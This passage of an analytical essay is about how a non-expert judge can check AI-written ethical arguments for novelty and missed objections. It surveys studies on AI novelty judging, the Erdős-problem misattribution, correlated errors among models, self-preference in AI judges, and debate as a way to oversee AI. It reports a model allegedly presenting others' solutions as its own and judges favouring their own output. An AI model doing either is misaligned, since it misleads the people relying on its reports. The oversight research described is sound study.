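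People who expect plagiarism may see too much of it. In four cases the original authors lowered a score by at least two points. The researchers didn't check any human-written proposals for sources, so the 24% doesn't show that AIs borrow more than people do. But the researchers had limited time and may have missed some sources.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether AI models could do this work. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a proposal together with its source, each recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to search an academic database for the source, GPT-4o succeeded 68.5% of the time and Claude 51.3%. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the research tool OpenScholar each caught none of the 36 proposals they received. Since the models were much better at comparing two texts than at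 finding the right text to compare, an AI may be quite useful to a judge who already suspects a particular forerunner but much less useful to one who doesn't know where to look.

### Correct but already in print

People can check a mathematical proof without knowing whether anyone else has published it. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. He has since deleted the post, which Olson (2025) quotes in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

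Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. His label "open" meant only that he hadn't seen a solution. On Bloom's account, the model had done a useful literature search, which Weil then described as a discovery, though Olson accuses the model itself of presenting other people's answers as its own. The papers did solve the problems, so rechecking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake.

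A Google DeepMind team met the same difficulty on a larger scale. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they ran an AI system called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom then listed as open. It produced 212 answers that its own checker considered potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers |
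|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in print | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new, at least in part | 4 |

Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions. The number fell to four as they and outside experts found more prior work, and none of the reductions came from errors in the mathematics. They say the longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether the solutions were already published and whether they answered the intended problem. They consider four an upper bound.

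Some of the earlier solutions were very hard to find. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered one Erdős problem, though its authors seemed not to know they had solved it. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese competition for selecting Olympiad contestants. Aletheia had apparently solved both by itself, and its reasoning logs showed no sign of copying. But it might have absorbed the solutions in training, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

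Checking the mathematics wasn't always simple either. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first proof for one problem. Four accepted it and the fifth rejected it because of a step he considered too loose, and they never agreed. But they could argue about the proof without reading anything else, whereas they would have had to read other work to find out whether somebody had published it in 1981.

AI systems have since done more original mathematics. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that many AI solutions to Erdős problems were less original than they looked, but presents one by GPT-5.4 Pro as an exception. Researchers can also choose their problems more carefully. For Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked 68 problems that were open as of August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them in Lean, a program that checks every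 step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%). Lean can confirm that the proofs are valid, but people still have to know the literature to say that the problems were open.

### Asking an AI whether an idea is new

Four studies from 2026 give a judge who doesn't know the literature reasons to be cautious about relying on an AI's verdict on whether an argument is new. The studies compared such verdicts with those of human experts, mostly in computer science.

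AI evaluators seldom say that an idea isn't new. Schopf and Färber collected 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty, and graded the ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven AI models then graded 277 of the ideas. Fifteen of these had a grade of 1, and no model correctly identified any of them. The models still gave many of the same reasons as the reviewers, so a judge could read a sensible explanation followed by the wrong grade.

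The best model, GPT-5, missed the reviewers' grade by 0.93 points on average. That sounds close, but the distribution of grades in the test shows otherwise. A program that gave every idea a 3 would miss by

(15 × 2 + 60 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 81 × 1 + 34 × 2) / 277 ≈ 0.86 points,

which is slightly better than GPT-5. Such a program would of course say nothing about any particular idea.

A much larger study found the same preference for the middle. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own recent preprints, 121,640 in all, across biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The scientists rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Three AI evaluators rated the same hypotheses,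 and their ratings bunched in the upper middle of the scale. No evaluator's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of the three measures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

AI evaluators can also prefer the opposite of what experts prefer. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions reconstructed from published papers. Two experts and two AI evaluators looked at 50 pairs and, for each pair, chose the less obvious question or called a tie. One expert chose the published paper's question in 78% of the pairs, and the other did so in 56%. The AI evaluators chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% and 52%. The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, but that was still more than the 22% to 40% on which each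 agreed with the AI evaluators.

The experts complained that GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the AI evaluators which question was more tied to its background papers, they usually named GPT-5.5's. The evaluators could therefore recognise the fault, but they didn't take it into account when judging novelty. Measuring text similarity didn't help detect it, because the published authors' questions were slightly closer to the background papers in wording and topic than GPT-5.5's were.

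Small changes in the instructions can also reverse an AI's verdict. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked six AI models which of two ideas was novel. In one version of the prompt, they mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When they left this out, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs that included an AI-written idea. Whenever the verdict changed, at least one of the two verdicts must have been wrong. Rewriting the ideas as short plans also shifted some models' results, usually by less.

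### Giving the AI earlier work to read

Giving the AI relevant earlier work may not be enough for it to tell whether an argument is new. Schopf and Färber supplied about 25 titles and abstracts with each idea, and their models still failed to identify the ideas that weren't novel. Bao and colleagues compared three evaluators, and the best was OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which could search the literature. The other two were different models, so we can't tell how much the search contributed. When the researchers also told the evaluator to adopt the scientist's outlook, using the scientist's own ideas, it sometimes judged novelty less accurately because the retrieved work and that outlook supported different conclusions about what was new.

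Sternlicht and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving the same models the same ideas with and without five abstracts of related work. The abstracts improved some models' accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, but made little difference to others and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers then examined ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the idea combined two known concepts in a way that reviewers had considered novel. The AI also rated it novel without the abstracts, but when given abstracts of separate papers on the two concepts, it classified the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another case, the AI correctly classified an idea as a broad mixture of known parts without the abstracts, but rated it novel with them.

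An AI that retrieved Harsanyi's paper and a textbook chapter on maximin might make the first of these mistakes and conclude that Rawls had added nothing. The second mistake is assuming that an argument is new because a search found nothing.

### Why the results differ

The four studies don't agree on how bad AI evaluators are, partly because they set different tasks.

| Study | Who set the standard | What the AI had to do | Result |
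|---|---|---|---|
| Schopf and Färber | Conference reviewers who largely agreed | Choose one of five grades | Best score 17 out of 100 |
| Bao and colleagues | Authors of the underlying papers | Rate a hypothesis | No correlation above 0.35 |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Two experts | Choose the less obvious question | 22% to 40% agreement with the experts |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | Reviewers who agreed about very strong or very weak papers | Call an idea novel or not | Best score 80 out of 100 on human-written ideas with the standard prompt |

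The scores of 17 and 80 are both macro-F1, which gives each answer equal weight and penalises both misses and false alarms. Sternlicht and colleagues tested newer models, offered them two answers instead of five, and used only papers at the extremes. Their score of 80 therefore shows that the best model can often tell a highly praised idea from a poorly received one. Most arguments that reach a judge will fall between those extremes.

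The experts also judged novelty by different standards. The scientists who rated hypotheses for Bao and colleagues gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own ideas. Someone who has thought about a problem for years will find fewer things new than a reviewer would, so the scientists' ratings partly measure what was new to them. Conference reviewers also know only part of the literature. None of the four studies searched everything in print, so an AI could agree with the experts every time and still call an old idea new.

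A model's judgment of novelty also depends on how the question is asked. Bao and colleagues tested o4-mini Deep Research on pairs of hypotheses that scientists had ranked for novelty. When the model rated each hypothesis separately, its ratings matched the scientists' ranking 43% of the time, partly because it gave so many hypotheses nearly the same rating. When it compared the two directly, it matched their ranking 61% of the time. But direct comparisons changed when the researchers rephrased the same question. Models released since these studies may do better. A judge who uses one should at least ask the question in several ways and distrust a verdict that changes with the wording.

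### From science to ethics

None of the four studies tested ethical arguments, and Schopf and Färber warn that their data doesn't represent the standards of novelty in many areas of the humanities. The nearest evidence comes from the study by Bao and colleagues, in which social scientists rated AI hypotheses as less novel than scientists in any other field did. The researchers suggest that AI does worst in fields with several competing interpretations. Ethics is such a field, but the hypotheses were empirical, so this is only a hint.

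A medical researcher can contribute something new by testing an old idea on new patients, because nobody knew the result. Ethics usually has no experiments, so a philosopher who repeats an old argument has normally added nothing. The AI evaluators had a task rather like the judge's, since Sternlicht and colleagues removed experimental results from the human-written abstracts before the AIs saw them. The lack of an experiment is a bigger problem when a search finds no earlier version of the argument. A correct proof is correct even if nobody has published it, but an ethical argument may be unpublished because philosophers thought of it, saw what was wrong with it and moved on. The judge therefore can't treat an apparently new argument as a good one until someone has looked for objections to it.

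Differences in vocabulary are likely to be a greater problem in ethics than in machine learning. The researchers who recognised the "resonance graph" as copied worked in the same narrow field as the original authors. Moral philosophers have written in many languages over more than two thousand years, and economists, lawyers and theologians have discussed the same questions in their own terms. A judge who searches for "veil of ignorance" could easily miss Harsanyi's 1953 article, which appeared in an economics journal and doesn't use Rawls's phrase. Short pieces are easy to miss too. Ten years before Taurek's article, Elizabeth Anscombe argued in a note, "Who Is Wronged?", that a doctor who gives a scarce drug to one patient instead of five need not wrong any of the five.

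A new argument can also look old because its words and examples are familiar. The Chinese philosopher Mencius argued that compassion belongs to human nature, since anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. In a 1972 essay on famine, Peter Singer argued that we should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, and that for similar reasons we must give much more to distant strangers. Singer was not restating Mencius's argument, but a search tool that compares texts by topic may well pair the two.

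A judge can make a similar mistake when an author defends a familiar position in a new way. Utilitarianism was already old in 1955, when Harsanyi published a mathematical argument that supports it. He assumed that each person's preferences, and society's, obey the usual rules for rational choice under risk. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. It follows that social welfare, *W*, is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

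*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Critics including Amartya Sen have questioned whether this sum measures welfare in the sense utilitarians need. But Harsanyi's argument was still new, because Jeremy Bentham and Mill had not derived the sum from these assumptions. Someone who compared only the conclusions would have missed this and reported that Harsanyi was repeating Bentham.

The judge should therefore compare arguments premise by premise, and look separately at any new case or reply. The verdict "this argument is new" is too broad to check, so the judge can instead name the closest forerunner found, state how the AI's argument differs from it, and claim that the difference gives specialists something further to answer. For Rawls, the forerunner would be Harsanyi's 1953 article, and the difference would be the use of maximin by people who don't know the odds. A specialist can contest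 the verdict by naming a closer forerunner, showing that the forerunner already contains the supposed difference, or explaining why the difference doesn't matter to the debate. The judge can establish the difference by reading the two texts side by side. But the choice of forerunner is only as good as the search, and the judge will usually need a specialist's help to tell whether the difference matters.

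## Keeping the check independent of the AI being judged

A judge who can't read the whole literature may ask the AI that wrote an essay to help check it. The AI can restate the claim, suggest search terms, choose sources, summarise them and say whether an objection applies. But if it left an objection out of the essay, it may well leave the same objection out of the check.

### Where the AI can enter the check

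Suppose an AI writes an essay arguing that governments should let people sell a kidney. Its main argument is that adults may already take dangerous jobs for money, some of which are at least as dangerous as giving up a kidney. The essay answers the objection that poverty forces people to sell, but it doesn't mention a different objection from the philosopher Simon Rippon. He argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2014 that a legal market would harm poor people by exposing them to pressure to sell a kidney to pay their bills.

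The judge asks the AI to restate the claim and gets "adults may sell their kidneys". This leaves out the legal market that the essay recommends, though the omission is easy to miss. Rippon's objection is about what such a market does to people who would rather not sell, so it looks irrelevant to the restated claim. A mistake is probably most harmful at this step, since every later step starts from the restatement.

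The AI then suggests searching for "bodily autonomy", "paternalism" and "voluntary consent". Philosophers use these terms, and searching for them turns up a large literature, so the judge has no sign that anything is missing. But none of the searches would match Rippon's title, which uses the phrase "imposing options" on people in poverty. If the searches return sixty texts and the AI picks ten, it may pick the critics whom the essay already answers. The judge sees ten serious articles, several of them critical of markets, and never looks at the other fifty.

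An AI could miss Rippon's objection even if his article is among the ten. It could misstate the objection as the claim that poor people can't freely consent to a sale, which the essay already answers. Or it could summarise the article correctly but decide that the essay deals with the objection, because one paragraph includes a promise that nobody will be forced to sell. A tenant whose landlord expects her to sell a kidney rather than fall behind on the rent isn't forced in that sense, but she is under the pressure Rippon describes.

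### What a further check adds

Judges often respond to doubts about one check by running another. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. Let *O* mean that the literature contains a serious objection to the essay. A follow-up check is independent of an earlier search if

P(*follow-up misses it* | *O*, *search missed it*) = P(*follow-up misses it* | *O*).

To define independence from the AI being judged, we replace "search missed it" with "the AI left it out of the essay". The condition *O* matters because when there is nothing to find, both checks will come back empty, and that agreement is harmless.

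In the earlier example, 60 of 100 essays faced a known objection. A search with 80% recall missed 12 of these and found nothing for 52 essays, so an essay with no result had a 23% risk of facing a known objection. The judge now runs a follow-up check with 70% recall on those 52. If the check's misses are independent of the search's, it catches 70% of the 12 and leaves 3.6, and the risk falls to 3.6/43.6, or 8%. If the check misses all 12, the risk stays at 23%.

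The follow-up can miss all 12 and still have 70% recall if it finds 42 of the 48 objections that the search already found. The judge therefore can't learn much from a second check's recall unless somebody has measured it on the cases that the first check missed. A second check with only 40% recall, but whose misses are independent of the first's, would help more, cutting the risk from 23% to 15%.

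### Whether different models miss the same things

Asking another company's model may not give an independent check, because it may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how several hundred models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection of 71 models, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another collection, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

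Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right 36% of the time and both would make the same mistake about 5% of the time, so they would agree 41% of the time. If they actually agree 70% of the time, κ is (0.70 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers, and every marker gave higher scores to models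 more like itself. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the marker.

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones still seem to make similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to 400 prompts. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When the researchers added three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between two Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between these leading models and weaker ones that anyone can download.

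The task in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is closer to deciding whether an objection applies. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and said whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human readers. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth roughly

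*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

independent votes. Here that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous it was right 90.9% of the time, which is good but nowhere near the near-certainty that nine separate opinions would justify.

We can put these correlations into the kidney judge's calculation. The search misses 20% of objections and the follow-up misses 30%, so the chance that both miss an objection is 0.06 + 0.183*φ*.

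| Correlation between misses | Where researchers measured it | Risk after both checks find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere (full independence) | 8% |
| 0.07 | A leading model and a weaker downloadable one (Hossain and colleagues) | 10% |
| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 16% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 20% |
| 0.76 | Nowhere (the highest possible with these two recalls) | 23% |

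These are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how often two models overlook the same objection in ethics. But if the correlation is near 0.56, a follow-up by another company's best model would remove only a small part of the risk.

Naming objections is an open-ended task, unlike picking an answer from a list, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that models converge on open-ended tasks too. In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers fell into two groups, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They found many smaller groups, and they point out that answers to the same prompt score as similar even when the ideas differ. Still, 80.5% of the answers they collected from 15 newer models mentioned a river. If models converge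 on objections as they do on metaphors, a judge who asks several models for one objection each will mostly get the same one, and should ask each one for many.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that models agree because developers train them in similar ways on overlapping text from the web. An objection found mainly in a little-read journal or an offline book would then be missing from all the models.

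### When the AI marks its own essay

An AI asked to judge its own essay may also favour it because it wrote it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and when the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the preference grew in proportion.

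Later work made the finding less clear. A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, and so choose its own by guesswork. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments with a control for this. Whenever a model's own answer was wrong, they replaced it with an equally wrong answer from another model and recorded how often the judge chose the replacement. Guesswork explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own text, nine marked it down and three did neither.

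*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found self-preference in all eight of the recent models it tested. The models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. The bias is the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is 2. The bias averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

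This measure is fairer than counting how often a model prefers its own answer. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models usually ranked that answer first too, so its bias was only 0.97. Physicians had not finished their blind review, so we don't know which rankings were more medically accurate.

Using a related model as the judge doesn't remove the bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no model judged its own answers, but models still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than models from other families did. Familiar wording seems to account for much of this, since the family effect shrank by 61% when the researchers adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the model judging it.

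The control used by Roytburg and colleagues also shows that the medical experiment doesn't establish why a model rates its own answers highly. A model that ranks a certain drug as best will recommend it and then rate that recommendation highly, even without a bias toward its own prose. Someone using an AI to judge an ethical essay gets a lenient verdict from either cause. Rewording the essay may help if the AI is responding to familiar phrasing, but it won't help if the AI never learned Rippon's objection.

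A third possibility is that the AI could find the fault but doesn't look for it in its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% on the benchmark's measure of this blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for fourteen open-source models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. A judge with no other AI available should therefore at least open a new conversation and present the essay as someone else's. However, the benchmark tested mistakes in reasoning and fact, and a missing objection leaves no faulty sentence to notice.

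### Reported objections and reported absence

If the AI that wrote the kidney essay names Rippon's article, the judge can find it, read it and see whether it contains the objection, regardless of who suggested the article or how biased the AI was. If the AI instead reports that there are no further objections, the judge has no article to check, and a list of the texts the AI searched wouldn't show which ones it missed.

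The judge can therefore accept suggestions from anyone, including the AI being judged, but should give little weight to its assurance that nothing is missing. For the same reason, the judge shouldn't decide by a vote among models. If one model out of five names an objection and the others find none, the judge should read the cited passage. Adding weaker models can make a vote less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined five weaker models with six leading ones, the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. But weaker models can still help a judge who checks every objection, because they may find one that the better models all missed. The only drawback is the time spent reading bad suggestions.

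Two lists of confirmed objections can give a rough estimate of how many are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one check finds six objections, another finds five, and three are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 5/3 = 10. The lists contain eight different objections, so about two are still missing. This estimate assumes that the checks are independent. If the second check tends to find what the first one found, all five of its objections may be on the first list. The estimate then becomes 6 × 5/5 = 6, and the judge would conclude that none are missing even though the second check added nothing.

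A judge who wants to reject the essay can easily confirm that Rippon made this objection. Confirming that nobody has answered him is harder, because that is another claim about what the literature lacks. Luke Semrau did answer him, in the same journal in 2015, arguing that regulation could easily prevent the harmful kind of pressure. An AI asked to attack the essay might omit Semrau's reply, just as the essay omitted Rippon's objection.

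Confirming an objection also means checking that the cited passage gives the reason the AI reports. Suppose the AI reports that Immanuel Kant opposed selling organs because the buyer uses the seller merely as a means, and cites *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The judge finds a passage where Kant says that giving away or selling a tooth to be transplanted into someone else's mouth is a way of partially murdering oneself. So Kant did object, but the AI has the reason wrong. He is discussing people's duties to themselves and doesn't mention the buyer. He also condemns giving the tooth away, so his objection would count against donors as well as sellers.

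A careful reader with no background in Kant can get that far, but will find it much harder to say which principle lies behind the remark and whether it covers a kidney given to save a life. Kant allows the amputation of a diseased limb, and his interpreters disagree about what follows for donation. If the judge asks the AI to choose an interpretation, the check depends on the AI again at the point where the essay has most to gain. It is safer to ask for the rival interpretations, with the passages that support each, and check whether the essay can answer the objection under all of them. If it can, the judge can leave the dispute to scholars. Otherwise, the judge can report that the objection applies on one reading of Kant and say which.

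### Comparing the remedies

None of the usual remedies protects every step.

| Remedy | What it takes out of the AI's hands | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and indexes edited by people | The list of objections and sources | The editors' own gaps, some of which the AI may share |
| A model from another developer | The verdict on whether an objection applies | Errors that models have in common |
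| Queries written before seeing the AI's | The restatement and the search terms | The judge may not know the philosophers' vocabulary |
| Reading the cited passage | The summary | Objections that nobody has cited |

The case for using another developer's model as the checker is strongest when the task is to spot a mistake in a given answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. It defined a checker's gain as the share of right answers among those the checker accepted, minus the share among all the answers. If 60% of all the answers are right and 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from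 their own family.

This is compatible with the finding that models from different companies share their errors, because a model from another family can check an essay better than the model that wrote it and still have many of the same blind spots. Lu and colleagues also found the largest gains in mathematics and logic, where a checker can work through each step, so the gains in ethics may be smaller. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models only for judging, but warns that overlapping training text may preserve the bias. A judge who follows this advice needs to know which model a tool runs on. PhilLit, for example, runs on Claude, so it is a better check on an essay by GPT than on one by Claude.

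Writing the queries first takes a few minutes and guards against mistakes at the step where they would affect the most later work. The judge reads the thesis and premises, restates them, writes down some search terms and runs the searches before asking the AI for anything. These searches will often be poor, since a newcomer won't think of "commodification", a common heading for objections to selling body parts. But they fail because the judge doesn't know the vocabulary, not because of the AI's view of the debate, and even a weak check can help if it fails for different reasons. The judge can then add the AI's terms to the list. Arguing with the AI at this stage is unlikely to help, since it may just adopt the judge's view, as Quiggin's research tool did.

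An edited encyclopedia is probably the best single remedy when an AI wrongly reports that there are no published objections to an argument. A specialist has listed the main objections without having read the AI's essay. The judge can compare that list with the essay one objection at a time, without using an AI.

Edited sources also leave things out. One philosopher, Stephen Wilkinson, wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s entry on the sale of human organs and chose which objections to include and how much space to give each. The entry is in English and belongs mainly to the analytic tradition. Iran has had a legal system of paid kidney donation since 1988, and Iranian doctors and jurists have debated it in Persian as well as in English. A judge who relies on the entry may never learn which objection those doctors and jurists consider most serious.

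The AI may have the same gaps as the encyclopedia, because developers very likely train their models on it and on much of the literature behind it. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, warns that these models may reproduce Western-centred canons and marginalise other traditions, though it does not measure this. If the warning is right, the encyclopedia and the AI will tend to miss the same objections, and checking one against the other will be least useful for arguments from outside the English-language canon.

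This is a good reason to use more than one edited source, but not to go back to the AI. The encyclopedia's omissions are at least stable, and Wilkinson's name is on the entry, so anyone can check his bibliography and point out what is missing. An AI may give a different list each time. The judge can also add a source with different gaps, such as a handbook of Islamic bioethics or a review of the Iranian system by people who work in it. If the judge can't read Persian, using an AI translation brings a model back into the check. The judge should then use a different developer's model and ask for a full translation of the passage, because the model could leave out something important in a summary.

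## Asking opposing critics and specialists for missing objections

A judge who has searched the literature and still suspects a gap can ask a critic, a person or AI whose task is to find what is wrong with or missing from the argument. The judge then only has to understand each objection and decide whether it matters, which is usually much easier than thinking of it. For example, a reader who has never studied expressivism can follow Unwin's point about negation in a few minutes, though specialists took decades to find it.

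A judge who asks critics for missing objections may accept a bad one because the critic puts it well. Suppose an AI argues that people should stop buying factory-farmed chicken because each purchase causes a bird to suffer. It defends at length the claim that chickens can suffer, but doesn't mention the inefficacy objection, which is well known to philosophers who write about food. According to this objection, farms and shops deal in such large numbers that one purchase almost certainly doesn't change how many birds farmers raise. A good critic would raise this objection, but might also make thirty other complaints.

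### One AI critic

The simplest arrangement uses one AI critic, from a different developer than the model that wrote the essay, although even unrelated models tend to make the same errors. The judge gives the critic the essay and asks which objections specialists would expect a defence of its conclusion to answer. For each objection, the critic must name the premise it attacks, a published source, and the passage in the essay that comes closest to answering it. If the critic raises the inefficacy objection, it should name the premise that each purchase causes a bird to suffer, and report that no passage defends that premise. The judge then reads the source and rereads the essay to check both claims.

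AI critics have become very good at finding some kinds of fault. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes an experiment led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. In 2008, researchers planted errors, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients, in three papers on clinical trials, and 607 human reviewers found 27% of them. Rust's team gave the same papers to 15 language models, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because nobody had asked them to list every error and many may have stopped at the first fatal one.

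This was a known-answer test, and a similar one for ethics would be very useful. But medical researchers largely agree on what a sound trial needs, so a model can check a paper against those requirements, while most ethical questions have no such checklist. A detection rate also doesn't count a critic's unfounded complaints.

A little evidence suggests that people find it easier to assess criticism than to produce it. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper after receiving the same AI critique of it. All four found this easier than writing a full review. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have made their ratings more alike, though four people are too few to show it. A judge can guard against this by writing down a view of the essay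 before reading the criticism.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

The judge can also have two AIs debate whether the chicken essay leaves a standard objection unanswered. The critic states the objection, and the defender either quotes the passage that supposedly answers it or explains why specialists wouldn't expect an answer. They continue for two or three rounds, and the judge can question either of them before deciding. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from how well each expert answers the other. Unlike in an essay by one AI, neither side in a debate chooses its opponent's arguments.

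AI safety researchers have studied debate mainly as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which the judge hears one AI argue for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments from 2024, which are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges and let the stronger AI choose which answer to argue for. Adding an opponent gave no consistent advantage overall. It helped when the AI had chosen the wrong answer and did some harm when it had chosen the right one.

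Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges online, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim about the disease was true or false, then either questioned two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or heard a single copy argue for a randomly chosen side. Each format produced 448 usable sessions.

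| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The sessions in which a single adviser contradicted the judge most closely resemble a judge hearing from one critic. The adviser changed the judge's mind in 62 of 83 sessions (74.7%) when the judge had started with the wrong answer, and in 71 of 140 (about half) when the judge had started with the right one. Since more of these changes were for the worse than for the better, being persuaded by a lone critic was no sign in this experiment that the critic was right.

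Recchia and colleagues found weaker evidence that hearing both sides helps. They gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants could discuss each question with GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

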